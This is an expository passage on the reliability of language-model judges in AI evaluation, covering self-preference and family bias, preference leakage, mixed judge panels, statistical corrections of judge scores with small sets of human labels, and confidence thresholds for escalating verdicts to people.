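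CAPA measures how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, corrected for chance agreement as in Cohen's kappa. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so chance agreement here is the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions with ten options. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong options, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9 = 37.8% of questions. If they actually agree on 55%, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) = 0.28. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of its single choice.)

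Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The scores each judge gave candidates correlated with its similarity to them, measured by CAPA, at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflects quality, because better candidates also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but was still significant for all nine.

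In one case the bias reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The bias also appeared between similar models from different families, so a judge from another company may still overrate a candidate.

Familiar wording is another possible cause. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each response was to each judge. The geometric mean of the probabilities a judge assigned to a response's tokens was about 50% for responses from its own family and 25% for responses from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because shared training could make a response easier to predict and also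 more appealing for some other reason. Testing this would require an experiment that varies a response's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

Pombal and colleagues found that predictability explained less of judges' self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, open-weight judges still had a self-preference ratio of 1.48 among the responses they found most predictable. The ratio varied more with whether a judge recognised its own responses, from 1.88 when it did to 0.72 when it didn't. These judges saw no author labels, so removing labels cannot fully remedy the bias.

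### Candidates trained on a judge's output

Developers often train a model on responses written by a stronger one. If that stronger model, or a relative of it, later acts as the judge, the candidate may get an inflated score even though the two have different developers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They distinguished three relationships between the model that writes the training data and the judge:

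- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a base model on each set of answers, producing one "student" per teacher. They then compared the students in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the teachers as judges. Let W_own be a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and W_other its win rate when the rival student's teacher judges. Their score simplifies to

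leakage score = average over both students of (W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other)

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher does. Like the corrected lift, the score compares two judges on the same candidate, but it combines two biases because each judge is the teacher of one of the students.

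The next table gives the scores for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, from judges that vary in how closely they are related to the model that generated the training data.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
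| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge wrote the data for a second student, and the effect was almost as strong despite this intermediate step. The drop within families is harder to interpret. The judges from a different series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are both older and weaker. Their verdicts may be closer to random, which would produce a low leakage score even if they were just as biased.

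Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, with average scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar writing styles and preferences, so each rates the other's student as highly as its own. In that case, adding one to a panel would do little to offset the other's bias. The experiment had no unrelated judge to test this explanation.

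The effect depends on how the student learned. The score was 5.2% when the student was trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's preferences between pairs of responses, instead of on responses those models wrote. It was −2.7% when the student saw a few example responses in the prompt, without training. Diluting the judge's data with other text lowered the score roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

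The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a small text classifier identified a response's teacher 82.4% of the time. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

The researchers tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which they count as its students. They measured how many percentage points more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a student than wrongly rejected one.

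| Remedy | Excess errors in the student's favour |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changing the judge's prompt | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, which adjusts the verdicts using a held-out set, was the only method that helped much. Paraphrasing did not help here, although rewriting had nearly halved the leakage score in the other test. The two tests used different judges, candidates and measures, so rewriting is at best an unreliable remedy.

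### Results that barely change under another judge

Many evaluations check for family preference by repeating the judging with a model from another company. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) did this for seven systems that help an AI assistant remember facts about its user. Gemini 3 Flash produced the answers and judged them. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all 7,700 answers again and ranked the systems in the same order as Gemini on both benchmarks. The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.97. Claude's scores were 2 to 6 points lower than Gemini's on one benchmark and less than 2 points lower on the other.

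This is good evidence for the ranking but weak evidence about family preference, because all seven systems used Gemini to write their answers. If the Gemini judge favoured Gemini's writing, it would have raised every score and left the order unchanged. Claude's lower scores could mean that Gemini favoured its own answers or that Claude is stricter with all answers.

A fairer check compares candidates from several families. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents built on four models, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges, and reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. The scores for the quality of written descriptions support this, as the GPT judge scored the GPT agent 0.12 below the Gemini agent, and the Gemini judge scored it 0.09 below. On task accuracy, however, each judge scored the agent from its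 own family 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did. The GPT agent got 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while the Gemini agent got 0.85 and 0.90. These differences are well within the range that Awuni and colleagues found. Both judges still ranked the Gemini agent higher, because the two agents were much further apart than that.

The direction of family preference can also vary. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge preferred its family's feedback 3.8 points more often than the other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 points more often. A Qwen judge preferred its family's feedback 2.8 points less often, although Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judge had shown a lift of 7.6 points. Family preference should therefore be measured for each task and judge, since a correction borrowed from another study could make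 the scores worse.

### When a mixed panel cancels the bias

Suppose candidates A, B and C are equally good. The panel has one judge related to A, one related to B and one unrelated to any of them. Each related judge picks its relative 60% of the time and each of the other two candidates 20% of the time. The unrelated judge picks each candidate a third of the time.

| Comparison | A's relative | B's relative | Unrelated judge | Average vote for the first candidate |
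|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50.0% |
| A against C | 60% | 50% | 50% | 53.3% |

The biases cancel between A and B, but C is at a disadvantage against both because it has no relative on the panel. Unequal biases don't cancel either. If B's relative picked B only 54% of the time, A would get 52% of the votes against B. A balanced panel is fair only if every candidate has the same number of relatives on it and their biases are about equally strong. The lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured, which range from 3.4 to 8.4 points, suggest the biases will often differ in strength.

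Pombal and colleagues tested a mixed panel by taking the majority vote of five judges, each from a different family. These are the self-preference ratios on LiveCodeBench for each judge alone and for the panel on that judge's failures.

| Candidate | Judged by itself | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
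| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but it still passed GPT-5's failures four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two judges from other families must also have voted to pass each of these failures. The remaining advantage is more likely to come from subtle bugs and shared errors than from self-preference. The low ratios for Llama and Gemma fit this explanation, since weaker models tend to fail in more obvious ways. On IFEval, the panel lowered some ratios, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

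Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to accurate judges and only slightly to the mix of families, but their regression doesn't show this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's own ratio, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages.

The make-up of a panel can change outcomes even when the average bias is small. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced their balanced panel of four with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate. Not all of this is due to favouritism. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and using the Gemma judge alone changed 58.3%, largely because that judge tended to pick whichever response came first.

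Excluding judges related to a candidate is often safer than trying to balance their biases. For each pairwise comparison, a pipeline can count only the judges unrelated to either candidate. It loses some votes this way, and sometimes the best judge. Another option is to take the lower of two judges' scores, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* did. One judge that favours a related model then cannot raise the result, but scores are also stricter overall.

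Including related models on a panel can also distort measurements of bias. HealthBench has no programmatic answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a five-family panel as the reference. Against this reference, the open model gpt-oss-120b showed no self-preference (a ratio of 1.00), but the ratio rose to about 1.3 when they removed the model's own vote.

All these arrangements require a list of which models are related, and for preference leakage that list is rarely complete. Most developers don't disclose their training data, and Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree because they were trained on each other's output or on similar text. Suppose one candidate was trained on the output of GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and another only on human writing. A panel with one judge from each of those three families looks balanced, but all three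 judges may favour the first candidate.

A table of every judge's scores for every candidate can reveal some hidden relationships between judges and candidates. If one judge scores a candidate much higher than the other judges do, even after allowing for that judge's general leniency, the two may be related. But if all the judges favour the candidate equally, the table looks the same as it would if the candidate were better. Telling bias from quality then requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human labels.

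## How can a small set of human labels correct a judge's scores?

The simplest use of human labels is to spot-check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Finding no errors in the sample only limits how high the judge's error rate is likely to be. If the judge is wrong on a share r of all items, the chance that 100 random checks find no error is (1 − r)^100, which is 4.8% when r is 3%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 2.95% for 100 checks. For n error-free checks, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 to rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

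The bound is much weaker for rare items. If 5% of transcripts contain deception, 100 random checks will include about five deceptive ones. Even if the judge flags all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of deceptive transcripts, at the same 95% confidence level.

Most spot-checks find errors. A pipeline can use the reviewed sample to estimate how far off the judge tends to be, then correct the whole score. Correcting only the reviewed verdicts would barely change a score based on thousands of items.

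### Two corrections and one example

In an invented example, a judge passes 8,000 of a candidate's 10,000 responses, a raw score of 80%. People then label 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The judge had passed 160 of these and failed 40. People fail 24 of the 160 and pass 4 of the 40. "Pass" counts as positive.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: pass** | 136 | 4 | 140 |
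| **Person: fail** | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is 136/140 = 0.971 and its specificity is 36/60 = 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction based on these two rates in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. It inverts their formula for the expected score:

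true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A candidate with no good responses would score 40% with this judge, and a perfect candidate would score 97.1%. The observed 80% is 40 points above the bottom of that 57.1-point range, so the corrected pass rate is 0.40 / 0.571, or 70%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

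corrected score = judge's mean score on the unlabelled items − mean of (judge's score − human score) on the labelled items

The judge was too generous on 24 of the 200 labelled responses and too harsh on 4, so its average error is (24 − 4) / 200 = 10 percentage points. The corrected score is again 80% − 10% = 70%. The same formula works for graded scores. If the judge gives a response 4 and a person gives it 3, the error is +1.

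People also passed exactly 70% of the sample, so neither correction changes the estimate from the human labels alone here. The judge's scores show whether the sample is typical. If the judge had passed 170 of the 200 sampled responses, or 85%, the sample would probably contain too many good responses, because the judge passes only 80% overall. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 5 points from the human pass rate. Adjusting for chance differences between the sample and the full set makes the estimate more precise.

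The gain in precision follows from the variance of the corrected score:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the judge's errors) / n

where N is the number of unlabelled items and n the number of labelled ones. The first term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 9,800 = 0.000016. The errors are +1 on 24 items, −1 on 4 and 0 on the rest, so their variance is 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the second term is 0.13 / 200 = 0.00065. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 2.6 points, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or ±5.1 points. With the 200 human labels alone, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 / 200 = 0.00105 and the interval is ±6.4 points.

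A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

corrected score = human mean on the labelled items + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled items − judge's mean on the labelled items)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. The variance here is lowest when λ is about 0.74. The last column of the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

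| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 80% | ±0.8 points | none, because the score is biased |
| 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ±7.5 points | 145 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.1 points | 315 |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.8 points | 345 |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the corrected estimate. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so in this example using the judge that way makes the estimate less precise. The interval is wide because dividing by 0.571 magnifies every error in the numerator, and because the specificity estimate comes from only 60 responses. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting extra labels of whichever type adds more uncertainty, which here would mean responses that human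 labellers mark as failing.

### Why judges can't replace most of the human labels

Running the judge on a million more responses would hardly narrow the intervals in this example, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much a judge can ever contribute. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, unlimited judge verdicts multiply the value of each human label by at most

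1 / (1 − ρ²)

They proved that no unbiased correction that treats the judge as a black box can beat this limit for pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly sampled items. In the example, ρ² is 0.43, so the factor is 1.75, and the 200 labels can give at most the precision of 350 labels used alone.

Their main result applies when the judge agrees with people on no larger a share of items than the candidate gets right. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two and a correction can save at most half the human labels.

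For example, suppose a strong candidate gives 1,000 responses, 50 of them failures, and the judge is also wrong on 50. The judge is most useful if it catches every failure and its errors are all good responses that it fails. Even then, only half of the 100 responses it fails are real failures, and it takes human labels to show that proportion.

Without the judge's scores, the human labels have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Among the 90% of responses that the judge passed, the labels do not vary, and among the 10% that it failed, their variance is 0.25. The weighted average is 0.025, or 53% of the original variance, so the pipeline still needs 53% as many human labels as it would without the judge. If the judge instead missed 25 failures and wrongly failed 25 good responses, 78% of the variance would remain.

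If the candidate's pass rate is b, the original variance is b(1 − b). A judge that errs at least as often as the candidate fails leaves a variance of at least (1 − b)/2. The remaining variance is therefore at least 1/(2b) times the original, which is always at least half.

The limit of two doesn't apply in the worked example because the judge is better than the candidate. The judge agrees with people on 86% of responses, and the candidate passes only 70%. For a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the candidate, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of 2/ε, which here is 2 / (0.14 / 0.30) = 4.3. The actual factor is only 1.75, so a more accurate judge makes larger savings possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the next candidate passed 90% of the time and the judge still erred on 14% of responses, the limit of two would apply again.

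Measured savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some candidates but never reached it. Those models are obsolete, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the candidate, so it also applies to a current judge and a newer candidate.

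By the same argument, larger savings are possible when the judge is far more accurate than the candidate, which can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Having the judge report a probability instead of a verdict may also help. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the factor rose for every candidate. It slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 points less accurate but remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects, in case the judge was unusually good at some of them, helped little. With Claude judging GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

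### Making the most of few labels

Several studies from 2026 compare ways to use a small labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. For pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

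They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the raw judge's 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a standard 90% interval from that many human labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The correction removed the judges' bias, but using the judges doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. The judges' sensitivity and specificity totalled 1.14 to 1.46, compared with 1 for random guessing.

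A pipeline can estimate in advance whether a judge is worth using. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a version of the formula that allows for a limited number of judge verdicts:

equivalent human labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total items))

For the worked example this gives 200 / (1 − 0.43 × 0.98), or about 345, the same as in the table. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human label is worth about 1.5. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, slightly below the example judge's 0.63. The absolute gain can still be small. With 30 human labels and 300 judge verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 17 human labels, and collecting those may be less work than setting up a judge.

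Very small samples cause a further problem, because the pipeline must estimate the judge's errors and the best λ from the same few labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared and sets 15 as the minimum. Even if the judge matches the person on all 30 items, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, but the formula treats it as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition's labelled sample, one where the judge is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too harsh.

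Another approach is to restrict the estimates of the judge's error rates to plausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used the human labels to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates. They then found the pass rate and error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the error rates within those ranges. On sets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence, with separate ranges for each group, reduced it by up to about 30%, which is roughly the reduction that 43% more labels would give. The gains were largest when there were fewest labels.

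Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't rule this out, because it covers only unbiased methods. Shen and colleagues' method accepts some bias in return for less variance. If the range for an error rate is wrong and stays fixed, the resulting bias remains however many labels people add, and an unbiased method eventually does better. Shen and colleagues' ranges narrow as labels accumulate, which should limit the problem, but their mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates.

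Some scores combine several judgements about each item. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the correction to Precision@4, the share of a search engine's top four results that are relevant. People and judges label individual results, but the score is for the whole query. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and its estimate for the query is the mean of the four probabilities. The correction compares this estimate with the human score, query by query.

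Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human labels would give alone. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku cut it to 3.86 points, equivalent to about 40 labels, and cost $79 instead of $946. Judging 3,000 queries gave almost the same precision as judging 60,000, so most of the spending added very little.

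Divekar also ranked three versions of a working search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts. A trial on live users confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. A random guess would order three systems correctly one time in six, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The judge's uncorrected scores couldn't distinguish the versions, which Divekar attributes to a similar upward bias in all three. But adding the same amount to every score would leave the gaps unchanged, so the judge probably also shrank the differences, as judges with imperfect sensitivity and specificity do.

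### A length bias that hid an improvement

Correction matters most when a judge is biased about something that differs between the things being compared. Arawjo demonstrates this with evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. A developer has a tool that writes feedback after practice job interviews, and tells a new version to write more plainly, which also makes its feedback shorter. Because the data are simulated, the true difference is known, and the new version is 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. The simulated judge gives longer feedback higher scores, which almost exactly cancels this improvement.

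| | New version's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores, 60 sessions | −0.08 | −1.15 to 0.98 |
| Corrected with human labels for 15 sessions | +1.43 | 0.53 to 2.32 |

The change appears to have made no difference in the raw scores, but after the correction the new version is clearly better. The developer doesn't need to suspect a length bias, because the correction uses the size of the judge's errors, not their cause. A standard agreement check would have given no warning, since agreement between judge and person was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Over 60 random draws, the corrected lead averaged 1.46 points, but the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of them, so with so few labels the developer would often still have missed the improvement.

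Bias can also create a difference where none exists. Arawjo averaged the scores of six judges from six companies on 860 real student essays about four topics. The raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), although trained human raters who scored every essay found no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5.0% of the time, the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold.

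Using only the 120 human labels would have given about the same protection against a false finding. The judges improved precision, so that 30 human labels per topic gave about as much precision as 47 would have without the judges.

Uncorrected judges can produce false findings even when their agreement with human raters would reassure most researchers, as the panel's would have (a weighted kappa of 0.66). In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can be statistically significant and look like a real difference.

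### What the corrections take for granted

The labelled items must be a random sample of the items being scored. If people label only items that look suspicious, the judge's average error on them won't match its error elsewhere, and the simple formulas above no longer apply. The labels must also be accurate, because the correction moves the score towards the labellers' verdicts. If they wrongly pass 5% of responses, the corrected score will be about 5 points too high.

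Arawjo adds that developers should not use the same labelled items to improve the judge and to correct its scores. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it scores those 200 responses accurately, the judge will make few errors on them, and the correction will be too small for the rest.

Teams are most tempted to break the assumption that the labels come from the candidate being scored, because labels are expensive and collecting a new set for each new model seems wasteful. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen can remain unbiased when the labelled set and the test set differ, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

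Suppose the 200 labels in the worked example came from last year's model, and a team reuses them for a new model. In the first row below, the new model is better and the judge's error rates haven't changed. In the second, the new model is no better than the old one, but its mistakes are subtler, and the judge now catches 40% of them instead of 60%.

| New model's true pass rate | Judge's raw score | Rogan–Gladen with old labels | Prediction-powered inference with old labels |
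|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, same judge error rates | 91.4% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| 70%, subtler mistakes | 86.0% | 80.5% | 76.0% |

Rogan–Gladen is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it produces a false 10.5-point improvement for the new model. Prediction-powered inference is wrong in both cases because it subtracts the old model's 10-point error from the new model's score, which has a different error. The judge's verdicts don't show which case applies, so finding out requires labels for the new model's own responses.

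Judges' error rates vary from candidate to candidate. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. If a candidate correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so among such candidates a better one always gets a lower score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the damage on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Shared" means that labels for one model's answers were used to correct both models' scores.

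| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw scores put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. When both scores use the same error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared labels must have been Qwen's. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09, which means the judge was barely better than guessing.

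With separate labels, Rogan–Gladen gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler links this to the judge's poor quality. But PPI++ should be unbiased even with a poor judge, and its estimates were similar (13.3 to 14.2 points) with a second judge and with twice as many labels. An unrepresentative set of labelled questions might explain all of these estimates.

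Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, and the difference in J between candidates, before sharing any labels. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero. The shared correction in mathematics still showed a confident lead for Qwen, although the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels for both candidates, which removes much of the saving from sharing. A team that has those labels can correct each candidate's score separately.

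## Which verdicts should people check, and how reliable are their checks?

Correcting a judge's average score leaves its individual verdicts unchanged, so it isn't enough for a pipeline that acts on each verdict, for example by blocking a response or adding it to a training set. People can rarely check every item. With escalation, a pipeline can accept a verdict if the judge is confident or the panel agrees, and send the remaining items to a person or a stronger judge.

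### Setting the threshold

A judge that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so its stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding what to accept. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold with human labels instead. Their judges compared pairs of responses, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect human labels for about 500 pairs, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
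2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that reach it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, because the sample is small.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps while the bound stays within the chosen limit, and keep the last threshold before the first failure.

Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement. If 300 labelled pairs reach the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 21 of them (7%), the 90% upper bound is 9.3% and the threshold passes. With 24 disagreements (8%), the bound is 10.4% and the search stops.

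For a limit α and a threshold λ chosen this way, the method guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so about one labelled set in ten may produce a threshold that misses the target.

The better a confidence measure separates right verdicts from wrong ones, the more verdicts a pipeline can accept. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence scored 0.55 on this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompting the judge five times, each time with examples from a different human annotator, and averaging the resulting probabilities scored between 0.72 and 0.76.

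One study ran three judges, starting with the cheapest, and passed a pair to the next judge whenever the previous one wasn't confident enough. With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, the judges gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts whenever it was at least 90% confident covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, the three judges covered 63.2% of pairs with an 85% target and 79.1% with an 80% target. A pipeline would send the remaining pairs, which got no verdict, to people.

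The guarantee covers agreement with people, which may differ from correctness, and it assumes that future items resemble the labelled ones. It also applies only on average. Of 10,000 summary pairs, the judges would accept about 5,570, and up to 557 of those verdicts could differ from people's without breaking the guarantee. All 557 could involve the same kind of item, such as polished wrong answers.

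Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested escalation to people at Google DeepMind. Their judge checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy and was right on 87.7% of them. It rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the share of ratings that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with confidence of at most 62%, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly too high.)

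By these figures, the judge made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it never escalated to people.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

If people check only the verdicts on which judges disagree, they will miss any mistake that every judge makes. In Kohli's MNLI test, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, and this approach would have accepted them all.

Agreement between repeated answers from one model has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested models on difficult science questions, asking each question 50 times. The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so high agreement barely indicated correctness. GPT-4.1 is an old model and was answering questions rather than judging,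 but a judge's repeated verdicts can mislead in the same way.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tries to predict when a panel's agreement is unreliable. Three small judges from different model families decided whether factual claims were true without seeing any source. The method first tests the panel on false claims to measure how strongly the judges' mistaken acceptances correlate, and how much more often all three accept a false claim than they would if they erred independently. For example, if each judge misses 40% of false claims and their errors are independent, all three would miss the same 6.4%. If all three actually miss 16%, the ratio is 2.5.

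JuryProbe flags the panel if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the ratio exceeds 1.5 and the excess is statistically significant. The same judges then recheck every claim that the majority accepted, this time with a trusted source. The table shows results for claims in which the researchers had altered a number, averaged over ten splits with 150 true and 150 false claims each.

| Claims checked against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
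|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Claims on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Claims the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

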